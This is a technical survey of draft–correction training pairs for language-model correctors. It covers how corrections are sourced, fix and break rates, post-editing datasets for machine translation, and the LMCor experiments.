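# Draft–correction training pairs for language model correctors

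## What a draft–correction pair is and what a corrector learns from it

A draft–correction pair is a training example for a language model. It consists of a prompt, a draft answer, and a correction, which is the answer the model should learn to give after reading the prompt and the draft. A model trained on many such pairs is called a corrector. In use, another model, called the drafter, first answers the prompt. The corrector then reads the prompt and the draft and writes the answer that the user receives.

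Because this split leaves the drafter unchanged, developers can draft with a very large model, or with one that they can reach only over the internet and cannot retrain. The corrector can be small. Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to [Self-]Correct*, used a corrector with 1.3 billion parameters on drafts from GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, used a single corrector on drafts from eleven models.

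The hard part is getting the corrections. A person can edit the draft, or a dataset may already contain a good answer to the same prompt. A stronger model can rewrite the draft, or the drafter can try again until a new attempt gets a higher automatic score. One can also damage a good answer on purpose, then use the damaged version as the draft and the original as the correction. A corrector learns different things from these five sources because of how it is trained.

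### The training loss

Write x for the prompt, y for the draft and y' for the correction. The corrector assigns a probability p(y'|x,y) to every possible rewrite of the draft. Training lowers the following quantity, the loss, on average over all pairs:

−log p(y'|x,y)

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the loss is a sum over the tokens of the correction. Each token adds the negative natural logarithm of the probability the corrector assigned to it, given the prompt, the draft and the earlier tokens of the correction. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, and one with probability 0.1 adds about 2.30. Training adjusts the corrector's parameters to make the tokens in the corrections more likely.

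The loss rewards the corrector for imitating y', whether or not y' is true, useful, or even better than y. If an editor writes a wrong sum into the correction, training pushes the corrector towards it as hard as it would have pushed towards the right one. Quality is controlled earlier, when someone chooses which pairs go into the training set.

A low loss is also weak evidence that a model can repair errors. In training, the model predicts each token from the correction's true preceding tokens, but in use it has to continue from the tokens it has written itself. Qiu and Agarwal (2026) encountered this gap in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, where they trained two Qwen3 models on verified corrections to mathematical solutions. The models learned to predict the corrections, but none of the training variants made them better at recovering from a flawed partial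 solution, and more correction data sometimes lowered their accuracy elsewhere. This was a pilot, and the models were continuing their own solutions rather than rewriting a complete draft by another model. Still, the result is a good reason to judge a corrector by the answers it writes.

### One question, five pairs

The source of the draft determines which mistakes the corrector is trained on, and the source of the correction determines what behaviour it learns to imitate. Someone building a dataset can often vary one source and keep the other fixed, for instance by having human editors and a stronger model each correct the same drafts.

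Take an invented question. Pens cost 3 euros each; Ana buys 4 and pays with a 20-euro note; how much change does she get? The right answer is 8 euros. Suppose that the drafter sets the problem up properly and then gets the subtraction wrong, ending at 7. The five sources could yield these pairs:

| Source of the pair | Draft | Correction | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human edit | 4 × 3 = 12. 20 − 12 = 7. Answer: 7. | 4 × 3 = 12. 20 − 12 = 8. Answer: 8. | 2 |
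| Reference answer | 4 × 3 = 12. 20 − 12 = 7. Answer: 7. | The pens cost 12 euros, so Ana gets 8 euros back. | 11 |
| Stronger model's rewrite | 4 × 3 = 12. 20 − 12 = 7. Answer: 7. | Four pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 euros. The change is 20 − 12 = 8 euros. Answer: 8. | 10 |
| Higher-scoring sample | 4 × 3 = 12. 20 − 12 = 7. Answer: 7. | 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 12. 20 − 12 = 8. Answer: 8. | 8 |
| Corruption of a right answer | 4 × 3 = 12. 20 + 12 = 32. Answer: 32. | 4 × 3 = 12. 20 − 12 = 8. Answer: 8. | 3 |

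Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. The counts in the table include words, numbers and signs but not punctuation. Long answers tend to need more edits than short ones, so *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) divides the edit distance by the combined length of the two texts. On that scale, the human edit above scores 0.08 and the reference answer 0.48.

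The human editor changed two of the twelve symbols to produce the corrected version, called a post-edit. A corrector trained on such pairs mostly learns to copy, since only the two changed symbols provide information about subtraction.

A reference answer is a good answer that someone wrote without seeing the draft, so it doesn't show where the draft went wrong. *Generate Then Correct* (2026) describes a corrector trained on reference answers for a labelling task, in which a model turns a sentence into a list of structured opinions. Each training example combines the sentence, a first-pass list and the existing gold-standard list. A corrector trained on such examples can lower its loss without diagnosing any errors, by ignoring the draft and answering the prompt from scratch.

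Writing a new answer and finding a mistake in an existing one are separate skills, as Qiu and Agarwal also showed. They gave Qwen3 models of three sizes a worked solution to a problem and had them continue from a partial solution that contained an error. The models reached a valid solution in 74.5% to 88.5% of attempts. When asked whether a flawed partial solution was correct so far, again with the worked solution available, they flagged the error in only 13.0% to 25.5% of cases.

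The stronger model's rewrite in the table fixes the subtraction and also adds explanation in its own style. The loss covers both, so the corrector learns the stronger model's phrasing along with the fix, and it would learn that model's mistakes the same way.

The drafter produced the higher-scoring sample in another attempt. A value function, which automatically scores answers, gave it a higher score than the first attempt because its final number is right. A value function that checks only the final number would give the same score to "4 + 4 = 8. Answer: 8.", even though the reasoning is nonsense. Pairs of this kind are easy to produce wherever an automatic check exists, but their quality is limited by the quality of that check.

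Corruption works in the other direction, starting with the right answer. A program swaps the minus sign for a plus and carries the result through. The correction is certain to be right if the original was. But the program only makes mistakes its designer thought of, and a drafter that gets subtraction wrong may never do so by adding instead. *CECOR* (2026) describes a corrector for false factual claims that is trained in two stages to address this problem. The corrector first trains on damaged versions of true claims, with the same loss as above. It then trains by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and reward, on false claims from fact-checking datasets, so that it also sees errors that no corruption program made.

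### Whose mistakes the drafts contain

An on-policy draft comes from the current version of the model whose mistakes need correcting. Drafts from another model, an earlier version of the same model, or a corruption program are off-policy. Using the current version matters most when one model writes both the drafts and the corrections, because each training step then changes the drafts it will write next.

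Off-policy drafts bring a risk of distribution shift, where the drafts a corrector is trained on differ from those it is given in use. Kumar and colleagues trained a model on a fixed collection of drafts and found that it got better at correcting drafts of that kind but worse at correcting its own.

One remedy is to keep the target model's own drafts and use outside help only for the corrections. *The Bicameral Model* (2026) describes a pipeline that does this to produce training text for an interface between two coupled language models. The target model first answered the training problems of GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, and got 71.8% of them right. Claude, a stronger model, then corrected and annotated the answers, and a program checked that the final number matched the known solution. The stated aim was to keep the text close to what the target model would write by itself.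 In a planned variant, Claude would fix a single error and the target model would write everything after it, so that more than 95% of the tokens would be the target model's own.

### Unchanged pairs

The GSM8K pipeline kept correct draft answers as well as wrong ones. When a draft needs no change, the correction is a copy of it, and the two form an unchanged pair. *Generate Then Correct* calls these identity pairs and lets them be weighted differently in the loss from pairs with errors, although its default weights are equal.

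Without unchanged pairs, a corrector can learn to change every draft, including the right ones. In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to revise its own answers to yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ dataset. One version trained only on pairs with a wrong draft and a right correction. It corrected 98.9% of its wrong answers but also changed 98.7% of its right answers to wrong ones, and accuracy fell from 58.8% to 41.5%. The model had learned to say the opposite of the draft, which lowers the loss when every draft in the training set is wrong.

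A second version, trained only on unchanged pairs, learned to copy the draft. It kept 99.1% of right answers and corrected 1.0% of wrong ones. A version trained on a mixture of both kinds of pairs did far better than either, correcting 57.8% of wrong answers and making 16.3% of right ones wrong, which raised accuracy from 62.4% to 74.0%. Among the proportions tested, revision worked best with about 40% unchanged pairs.

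The yes-or-no format makes this an extreme case. GSM8K answers are numbers, so a wrong answer has no single opposite, and the model trained only on wrong drafts still improved from 33.1% to 42.2%. The model trained on the mixture ended slightly higher, at 44.2%, and changed about half as large a share of right answers to wrong ones.

### Accuracy after correction

The two percentages in these results have names. The fix rate f is the share of wrong drafts that the corrector makes right. The break rate b is the share of right drafts that it makes wrong. Let a be the drafter's accuracy. After correction, the right answers are the right drafts that survived, a(1 − b), plus the wrong drafts that the corrector fixed, (1 − a)f. Together they give the new accuracy:

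a' = a + (1 − a)f − ab

Suppose a corrector fixes 30% of wrong drafts and breaks 5% of right ones. If the drafter is 50% accurate, then in every 100 drafts the corrector fixes 15 of the 50 wrong ones and breaks 2.5 of the 50 right ones, so accuracy rises to 62.5%. If the drafter is 90% accurate, the same corrector fixes 3 of the 10 wrong drafts and breaks 4.5 of the 90 right ones, so accuracy falls to 88.5%.

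The break-even point is the accuracy at which gains and losses cancel:

(1 − a)f = ab, so f = a(f + b), and therefore a = f/(f + b)

With the rates above, that is 0.30/0.35, or about 86%. The corrector helps drafters below this level and harms drafters above it, as long as its two rates stay the same.

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) gives an equivalent condition, that the fix rate must exceed the break rate multiplied by a/(1 − a). The multiplier is 3 for a drafter with 75% accuracy and 19 for one with 95%. With the 95% drafter, a corrector that breaks 5% of right drafts must fix 95% of wrong ones to keep accuracy from falling. If it breaks more than about 5.3%, accuracy falls whatever the fix rate. For strong drafters, a low break rate is usually more valuable than a high fix rate.

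Measured rates show the same pattern. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) asked 29 open models to revise their own answers and counted how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. The models had no feedback or special training for the experiment, so they are not strictly correctors, but the same arithmetic applies. Four of the results follow, with break-even points calculated from Zhang's counts.

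| Model and task | Accuracy before | Fix rate | Break rate | Break-even point | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 64.6% | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 92.0% | 86.1% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 93.6% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 86.5% | 88.2% |

The two Llama models fix the same share of their wrong answers. The small one also changes nearly a fifth of its right answers to wrong ones, but its score still rises by more than 25 points because it had few right answers to begin with. The large one makes a much smaller share of its right answers wrong, yet its score falls. Olmo fixes a smaller share of wrong answers than either Llama model, but its score rises on the same task where the large Llama's fell.

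Accuracy before and after revision is not enough to calculate the two rates. Reitich illustrates this with an older experiment in which GPT-4 revised its answers to 200 GSM8K problems and went from 191 right to 183. Nine answers were wrong at the start, so the model may have fixed none of them and broken eight right ones, or fixed all nine and broken seventeen. Its fix rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Calculating both rates requires a record of whether each answer was right before and after revision.

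When a corrector runs repeatedly on its own output and the rates stay constant, accuracy moves towards the break-even point, f/(f + b), from any starting value. In the example, accuracy that starts at 50% rises to 62.5%, 70.6% and 75.9% over three rounds and approaches 86%, while accuracy that starts at 90% falls towards the same value. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this result and tested it on eight models and eight datasets. They measured the rates in a single round and used them to predict accuracy in later rounds, and the predictions fitted closely over five rounds. Their models were prompted to revise their own answers. Constant rates are a riskier assumption for a trained corrector, because from the second round on it revises its own corrections, which may look little like the drafts in its training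 pairs.

The rates also depend on which model's work the corrector reads. In one of Reitich's experiments, Llama 3.2 solved 500 arithmetic problems again after reading worked solutions by a model from the Mistral family. It fixed 32 of its 81 wrong answers but broke 114 of its 419 right ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, the Mistral model fixed 263 of 327 wrong answers and broke 10 of 173 right ones, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. Neither model was a trained corrector, but a trained corrector's rates measured with one drafter may also not hold with another. A better drafter can change the corrector's results because it leaves fewer mistakes to fix, and because those mistakes may be of a kind that the training pairs never contained.

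## Human edits of machine translations

Automatic post-editing is the longest-running use of human corrections as training data. A translation system writes a draft, a translator edits it, and a corrector learns to make similar edits to new drafts. *Can Automatic Post-Editing Improve NMT?* (Chollampatt, Tan and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to 1994, when Knight and Chander proposed a program to correct the articles ("a", "an" and "the") in English translations from Japanese.

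Each training example consists of a source text, a machine translation and a post-edit, which serve as the prompt, draft and correction. In one example, the source is "Will he send the gifts to the house?" The German draft, "Die Geschenke in mein Haus schicken?", leaves out "will he" and changes "the house" to "my house". The post-edit is "Wird er die Geschenke ins Haus schicken?"

Translation edit rate (TER) is a common measure of the distance between a machine translation and its post-edit. It is the number of word edits needed to turn the translation into the post-edit, divided by the number of words in the post-edit. Here, two insertions, one substitution and one deletion over seven words give a TER of 57%. A corrector is worth using only if its output has a lower TER than the uncorrected draft, and the output of many correctors has not.

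### Why minimal edits matter

The paper on *LangMark* (2025), a large collection of post-edits from the translation company Welocalize, includes the instructions its editors followed. They first compared the source with the draft and quickly decided which parts they could use. Then they made the necessary changes, "using as much of the MT output as possible". Last, they checked terminology, spelling and punctuation. The instructions also required the translation to read as if someone had written it in the target language, in the client's tone and style. It is hard to meet this requirement while keeping as much of the draft as possible, because editors can justify almost any rewording as more natural.

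Suppose three editors correct a draft translation that contains a wrong number and a correct but slightly stiff phrase. All three fix the number, but one leaves the phrase alone and the other two reword it in different ways. A corrector can learn to fix the number because the right one is in the source. The source and draft don't show whether or how an editor will reword the phrase, but the training loss counts those words too.

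In *Confident but Wrong*, Wijesiri, de Silva and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of having many stylistic edits in a dataset. They assembled about 66,000 English–Sinhala triplets from editors who were free to make stylistic changes as well as correct errors. In a sample of the literary texts, 49.5% of the post-edits were purely stylistic. Edits to news were mostly mechanical fixes such as punctuation and spelling.

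All three correctors trained on the literary texts made the drafts worse, raising the translation edit rate (TER) from 24.98% by 0.43, 0.87 and 5.80 points. In a sample of 200 drafts that all needed an edit, one corrector copied 71.5% word for word, and only 4% of its outputs matched the post-edit. On news and Wikipedia texts, the correctors' edits helped on balance, even though those drafts started with fewer errors. The literary set was the smallest, with 5,728 training pairs against 13,305 for news, so a shortage of data may have contributed.

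To test whether the literary corrector had learned any useful edits, Wijesiri and colleagues applied an increasing penalty to editing. At each generation step, they multiplied the probability of every token that did not appear in the nearby part of the draft by exp(−λ), then rescaled the probabilities. The corrector edits freely when λ is 0, gives a new token about a twelfth of its original weight when λ is 2.5, and can only copy when λ is large enough. If some of its edits were good, a moderate penalty should have filtered out the weaker ones and brought the TER below that of the draft. On the literary texts, however, the TER only fell towards the draft's level as editing stopped. Relaxing the penalty where the corrector was confident gave worse results than applying it everywhere, so its confidence did not reliably indicate which edits to keep.

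### Real and artificial post-edits

By the late 2010s, researchers had begun to doubt that post-editing still worked, because correctors had greatly improved the output of older statistical translation systems but barely improved that of neural ones. Chollampatt and colleagues suspected that the cause was a lack of data, since the usual training sets held fewer than 25,000 human post-edits. They compiled SubEdits, a set of more than 161,000 English–German triplets from the streaming service Viki, where volunteers had corrected machine-translated subtitles.

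They then trained the same kind of corrector on SubEdits and on much larger artificial sets. The artificial triplets, including those in an existing corpus called eSCAPE, use an independent human translation in place of the post-edit. The table also gives BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how much a translation's word sequences overlap with those of the post-edit.

| Training pairs | Number of pairs | BLEU (higher is better) | TER (lower is better) |
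|---|---|---|---|
| None, drafts left unchanged | – | 61.88 | 28.06 |
| Real post-edits | 141,413 | 64.53 | 23.72 |
| Artificial, mixed subjects | 5.3 million | 52.35 | 31.95 |
| Artificial, subtitles | 5.6 million | 50.51 | 32.78 |
| Artificial subtitles plus real post-edits, each repeated ten times | 5.6 million artificial, 141,413 real | 64.59 | 23.41 |

The corrector trained on real post-edits scored better with about a fortieth of the data. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which compares each output with an edited version of the draft, so a corrector that retranslates a sentence well in different words still gets a poor score. Human ratings avoid this problem. Chollampatt and colleagues had five translators rate how well translations kept the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5, for sentences that the corrector trained on real post-edits had changed in more than punctuation or formatting.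 The drafts averaged 3.4, the corrector's output 3.9 and the human post-edits 4.3.

The corrector improved with more training data. With about 13,400 post-edits, the size of a standard training set at the time, its output had a lower BLEU score than the drafts. With 25,000 it scored slightly higher than the drafts, and with 50,000 it gained about another point. The gains slowed after 100,000. The corrector helped most on bad drafts and could harm those that were already nearly perfect.

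SubEdits was also of little use outside subtitles. On drafts about information technology, a corrector trained on it lowered BLEU from 74.73 to 49.05. A much smaller set of post-edits from that field raised BLEU to 75.08.

### When to leave a draft alone

Welocalize and Duke University built LangMark from marketing documents of the software company Smartsheet. The paper reports 206,983 triplets in total, but its per-language counts add up to 200,445. The translations are from English into German, French, Spanish, Italian, Brazilian Portuguese, Japanese and Russian. Each language has between 28,000 and 33,500 triplets, except Russian, which has 8,648. The editors were professional linguists with more than five years of experience and native-level fluency, and they worked with the client's glossaries.

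The drafts came from a translation system tailored to Smartsheet's texts. Many would be acceptable in another context. For example, one German draft translated "pitch" as the word for tar, but the source meant a business pitch.

The experiments tested eight language models from 2024 on a tenth of the triplets. The models had no training on post-edits, but each prompt contained 20 similar source segments with their post-edits. The prompts left out the drafts of these segments, so they showed how Smartsheet's texts should read but not what the editors had changed. The table shows how much each model raised or lowered the drafts' chrF score, which measures shared character sequences on a scale from 0 to 100.

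| Model | Russian | Portuguese | Japanese | Italian | French | Spanish | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.78 | −0.23 | +3.72 | +0.21 | +0.79 | +0.55 | +0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +1.23 | −0.41 | +2.71 | −0.48 | +0.38 | +0.37 | −0.13 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | +0.02 | −0.26 | +1.47 | −0.18 | +0.24 | +0.17 | −0.28 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | +0.18 | −0.63 | +1.42 | −0.82 | +0.25 | +0.01 | −0.63 |
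| Llama 3.1-70B | +0.65 | −2.62 | −1.85 | −2.78 | −0.99 | −2.32 | −2.17 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.35 | −1.71 | −1.75 | −2.11 | −0.51 | −1.13 | −1.48 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −1.17 | −1.79 | −1.30 | −3.90 | −1.50 | −1.06 | −3.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.27 | −2.97 | −3.08 | −4.48 | −1.65 | −3.34 | −2.85 |

GPT-4o improved the translations in six of the seven languages, and in four when it had no examples in the prompt. Three other models made them worse in every language. These models are several generations old, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

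To explain the failures, *LangMark* compares the segments that each model changed with those that the editors changed. Recall is the share of the editors' changed segments that the model also changed, and precision is the share of the model's changed segments that the editors also changed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had high recall, so it changed more of the segments that needed work, but it also changed many that the editors had left alone. GPT-4o had lower recall and higher precision, and produced much better translations.

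Caution helps when most drafts are good, as expected from the break-even arithmetic for correctors. It also has a drawback, since even the most active models made fewer edits than the human editors. The scoring again favours small changes because the reference is an edited version of the draft. For these reasons, the paper calls for a measure that accounts for both the quality of the result and the number of edits.

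### Edits that depend on the whole document

LangMark consists of separate segments, often a sentence or a short phrase, which don't show the decisions translators make for a whole document. *APEX-VW* (Escribe, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps its documents intact. It uses seven texts from England's National Health Service about virtual wards, a form of hospital care at home, with 42,108 words in 2,712 segments. Four translation systems produced the Spanish drafts, one for each document. Two linguists edited the drafts and a third proofread them and made the terminology consistent.

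The term "virtual ward" shows why a corrector needs context from the whole document. In one text the term occurs 35 times, and the draft nearly always translates it as "sala virtual". The linguists preferred "unidad de hospitalización virtual" and had to make the same change repeatedly. In another text it occurs 254 times, and the system translated it as "sala virtual" 219 times, as "unidad virtual" 15 times, and in several rarer ways, such as "distrito virtual". The linguists had to settle on one term and replace the rest. A corrector that processes one segment at a time has no access to the term the editor chose three pages earlier, so it cannot keep a new document consistent.

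The linguists also changed much more than they needed to. They made 6,790 insertions, 1,285 deletions and 9,523 replacements, and the finished texts were about 11% longer than the drafts. Many insertions spelled out what the draft had left implicit. The extra changes may help a patient or a doctor, but they make it harder for a corrector to learn which changes were necessary.

### Repairs and revisions outside translation

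People can correct any text they can judge. *Learning to Repair* (Tandon, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to scripts, which are lists of steps for reaching an everyday goal. A language model wrote the scripts and crowdworkers repaired them. One script for seeing an alligator, for instance, allowed driving to the zoo before getting into the car.

The dataset has 1,542 examples, with 843 for training, 154 for validation and 545 for testing. Each contains a script, a corrected script and general feedback, such as "Get in a car before driving". The corrector outputs a short edit command, such as one to insert a step at a certain place, and a program then carries it out. This avoids training the corrector to copy the steps that are already right.

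The corrector produced exactly the expected edit in 38% of cases with the feedback, compared with 3.5% for a corrector trained on the same pairs without it. A script can have several faults and several good repairs, and a few hundred pairs were not enough for the corrector to learn which repair a person would choose.

Exact matching also counts some valid repairs as wrong. Tandon and colleagues examined 50 such failures and judged about 32% of them to be correct alternatives. They estimated the true accuracy at about 70% by adding 32 points to the 38% exact-match accuracy. However, the 32% applies only to the failures, so a better estimate is about 58%.

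IteraTeR is a much larger collection, with 172,692 edits that people made while revising Wikipedia articles, scientific preprints and Wikinews reports. People wrote both the drafts and the corrections. *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth, 2026) reverses edits from IteraTeR that had made a text more fluent. The improved text comes first and the original second, so each pair is an example of an edit that makes a text worse.

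They used these swapped pairs, the original edits and further examples labelled by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to train a classifier that detects whether an edit harms fluency. The classifier then supplied part of the reward for training a language model to edit rude or unclear arguments, so the swapped pairs were not used to train the corrector directly. Their advantage over pairs made by corrupting text with a program is that the worse versions contain faults people left in their own texts.

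### Cost, disagreement and missed mistakes

Human post-edits are expensive. In an experiment with 42 professional translators, described in *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), the fastest could process more than 300 characters of source text per minute. LangMark's source segments average about 16 tokens, or some 65 characters, so editing the whole dataset at 300 characters per minute would take about 750 hours. Most translators are slower. *SubEdits* suggests that a corrector for a new field may need tens of thousands of post-edits to be useful, so each new kind of text adds to the expense. Some developers now avoid it by having a stronger model edit the drafts, as *North Small Translate* (2026) describes.

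Tandon and colleagues stored human feedback and reused it on similar scripts to try to get more out of each contribution. On 72 test scripts they wrote to resemble earlier ones, reused feedback raised the share of exactly right edits from 6.9% to 16.7%. Feedback given directly on each script raised it to 22.2%.

Editors also disagree about what needs changing. Sarti and colleagues had professionals edit Italian and Dutch translations of the same English documents, some with possible errors highlighted. Without highlights, the Italian editors changed about 5% of the text and the Dutch editors 14%. With highlights, the Italians edited more than twice as much, and the Dutch about a third less. The researchers called the choice to leave a draft unedited "highly subjective", because it depended strongly on who the editor was.

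For *skLEP* (2025), a set of Slovak language tests made partly by translation, a native speaker flagged 30 translations as needing edits, but annotators who reviewed them judged 16 to be fine. Whether a draft is paired with an edited version or an unchanged copy can therefore depend on who reads it.

These differences can be hard to separate from differences between drafts. In APEX-VW, one linguist edited the output of two translation systems, with TERs of 6% and 10%. The other edited the output of the remaining two, with TERs between 34% and 55%. The second linguist may have received much worse drafts or may have rewritten more. No document went to both linguists, so the data are not enough to tell which.

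Editors miss some mistakes. Sarti and colleagues planted 13 serious errors in the drafts, such as a reversed number or an added negation. Editors who saw highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of them than editors who did not, so professionals working without highlights had missed some. Editors can also add errors, as in one Slovak post-edit that repeated a word by accident. An overlooked error is worse for a corrector than a missing example, because the pair trains the corrector to copy the error.

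### Drafts from systems since replaced

A post-edit corrects the mistakes one translation system made at one time, and newer systems make fewer and partly different mistakes. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot, 2026) compares translations from English into 54 languages. On an error score from 0 to 25, two versions of NLLB, a translation system from 2022, averaged 8.5 and 6.9 in their standard setting. Gemma 4 31B, a general language model from 2026, averaged 3.3 to 3.6. It also translated less literally than NLLB, though some other recent models translated about as literally as NLLB.

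NLLB produced the drafts for Sarti and colleagues' experiment and for one of Wijesiri and colleagues' five datasets. A corrector trained on post-edits of such drafts adapts to frequent errors and stiff, word-for-word phrasing. Better drafts will need fewer repairs, and the SubEdits corrector's trouble with nearly perfect drafts suggests that a corrector trained this way may make them worse.

Marmonier and colleagues also tested how recent models edit good drafts. They gave professional translations to six language models and asked for edits where necessary. Human editors had already revised the same translations. Of the drafts that passed a quality check, the human editors had changed 52.2%, while the models changed between 87% and 99%.

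Human editors were slightly more likely to revise a draft if it was literal, whereas all six models were more likely to revise one if it was free and idiomatic. The correlations are weak, at 0.03 for the human editors and between −0.07 and −0.105 for the models. Yet when the models did edit, five of the six made the text less literal more often than they made it more literal; the exception was a version of Olmo 3.

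Most of this editing did not improve the translations. The human drafts had an average error score of 3.0, measured against the human editors' final versions. Gemma 4 31B lowered it to between 2.8 and 2.9, and the other five models raised it, in one case to 5.7. None of the six was specially trained on post-edits for this test. A new set of human edits to good drafts would include pairs in which the editor changed nothing, which teach a corrector to leave good text alone. A set collected from a weak older system contains far fewer of these pairs.

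## Existing reference answers as corrections in LMCor

Many datasets already contain reference answers, so a developer can build draft–correction pairs without hiring editors. A model answers the prompts to produce the drafts, and the reference answers serve as the corrections. Vernikos, Bražinskas and colleagues (2023) tried this on four writing tasks in *Small Language Models Improve Giants by Rewriting Their Outputs* and called their corrector LMCor.

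### Five drafts, one reference

The main drafter was Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM model. Vernikos and colleagues prompted it with a task description and five solved examples, or one example for summaries because the articles are long. They collected five drafts per prompt, four sampled randomly and one generated by taking the most probable token at every step. They then trained the corrector, T5-base (250 million parameters), to produce the reference answer from the prompt followed by all five drafts. For translation, the drafter was XGLM, a 2.9-billion-parameter model that the first author could access more easily.

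Several drafts are useful if they contain different mistakes. In the paper's illustration, the corrector rewrites the first draft of a sentence but takes the word "American" from the second and "the Nobel" from the third. Vernikos and colleagues also trained a version of the corrector that was given only one draft, and an ordinary T5-base that was given only the prompt.

For grammar correction, the table gives F0.5, a score that combines precision and recall, with more weight on precision. ROUGE-2 measures how many pairs of adjacent words an output shares with the reference.

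| Task and score | Drafter alone | T5-base without drafts | Corrector, one draft | Corrector, five drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar correction (F0.5) | 59.9 | 59.4 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Restaurant descriptions (ROUGE-2) | 35.1 | 45.3 | 44.8 | 45.6 |
| English–German translation (BLEU) | 17.3 | 23.3 | 24.5 | 25.2 |
| One-sentence news summaries, XSum (ROUGE-2) | 10.5 | 17.0 | 16.4 | 16.5 |

The corrector beats PaLM by a wide margin on restaurant descriptions and summaries, but so does T5-base, which learned from the same references without drafts. The gap between the two small models is therefore the better measure of what the drafts contribute. Adding five drafts raises the score by 3.1 points in grammar correction, 1.8 in translation and 0.3 in restaurant descriptions, but lowers it by half a point in summarization.

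Picking the best draft would have worked better than the corrector in grammar correction, but not on restaurant descriptions or in translation. Vernikos and colleagues scored the draft closest to the reference, which nobody could identify in actual use because no reference would be available. It reached 63.9 in grammar correction, 37.1 on restaurant descriptions and 21.2 in translation.

Drafts help most when references are scarce. With 1,000 grammar examples, the corrector scored about 15 points more than T5-base without drafts, though PaLM alone still beat both. With 10,000 examples, the corrector matched PaLM. The benefit is smallest when the corrector is large. When Vernikos and colleagues used an 11-billion-parameter T5, the advantage from drafts in grammar correction shrank from 3 points to 0.5. That model already outscored PaLM without drafts, so the drafts it received were worse than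 the answers it could produce itself.

### Why the summaries got worse

Vernikos and colleagues suspected that bad drafts also explained the result on summaries, where PaLM scored far below T5-base. To test this, they trained another corrector on drafts by Pegasus, a model specialised in summarisation. The corrector scored 23.8 on ROUGE-2, compared with 23.9 for Pegasus alone, and improved three other overlap scores by 0.1 to 0.3 points. The corrector did much better with Pegasus's drafts than with PaLM's, which they took as support for their explanation.

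The Pegasus test gives limited support to the explanation that bad drafts made the first corrector score lower than the model without drafts. A corrector that copied Pegasus word for word would have scored the same as Pegasus, so the test shows only that good drafts lead to good output. Vernikos and colleagues also offered a second explanation, that an article and several summaries make a long input whose parts are hard to relate to each other. The test can't rule this out, because copying a good summary may be easy even when the input is long.

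### Changing the drafter

A corrector is more useful if it still works with a different drafter. Vernikos and colleagues trained the grammar corrector on PaLM-62B's drafts, then applied it without retraining to drafts from a smaller and a larger PaLM model.

| Drafter | Drafter alone (F0.5) | Corrector, one draft | Corrector, five drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-8B | 48.6 | 61.4 | 61.9 |
| PaLM-62B | 59.9 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
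| PaLM-540B | 65.4 | 63.6 | 65.2 |

The drafters' scores span nearly 17 points, but the corrector's scores with five drafts span little more than three. Changing the solved examples in PaLM-62B's prompt lowered PaLM's own score from 59.9 to as low as 56.2, while the corrector's score stayed between 62.3 and 62.9.

Vernikos and colleagues describe this as robustness, which is true for weak drafters, but the corrector lowered the strongest drafter's score by 1.8 points when given one draft and by 0.2 when given five. They suggest that varied drafts keep the corrector from adapting too closely to one model. Another possible explanation is that the corrector partly ignores the draft and answers the prompt itself, which would pull every drafter's score towards the corrector's own.

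### References are not edits

The pairs encourage this behaviour because they don't mark which differences between the draft and the reference are mistakes. One reference in the restaurant data begins "The Eagle is near Burger King in riverside". A draft that opens with "The Eagle is a riverside coffee shop near Burger King" would be just as accurate, and a human editor would leave it alone, but the training loss penalises the corrector for keeping it. Rewriting from scratch is therefore often the easiest way to lower the loss.

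In another test, Vernikos and colleagues hid the restaurant's attributes from the corrector, so it saw only the drafts. Its ROUGE-2 score fell from 45.6 to 44.5, still more than nine points above PaLM's. This corrector could compare the five drafts with each other but couldn't check them against the facts, so most of its gain probably came from rewording. All the scores measure similarity to references, and no people rated the outputs, so the experiments don't show how many readers would have preferred the rewording.

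*eSCAPE* (Negri, Turchi and colleagues, 2018) is a much larger example from translation. Negri and colleagues collected 7.3 million English–German and 3.4 million English–Italian sentence pairs from sources such as European Parliament debates, medical texts and software manuals. They translated each English sentence with an older statistical system and with a neural one, and paired each result with the existing human translation, producing about 21 million triplets of source, draft and correction. They acknowledged that the link between draft and correction was weaker than in real post-edits.

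Correctors trained on eSCAPE improved on the drafts by 1.0 to 1.7 BLEU points. However, the test compared their output with other independent translations from the same corpus, so rewriting drafts in the style of those translations raised the score. Chollampatt and colleagues scored correctors trained on such pairs against real post-edits and found that the correctors made the drafts worse.

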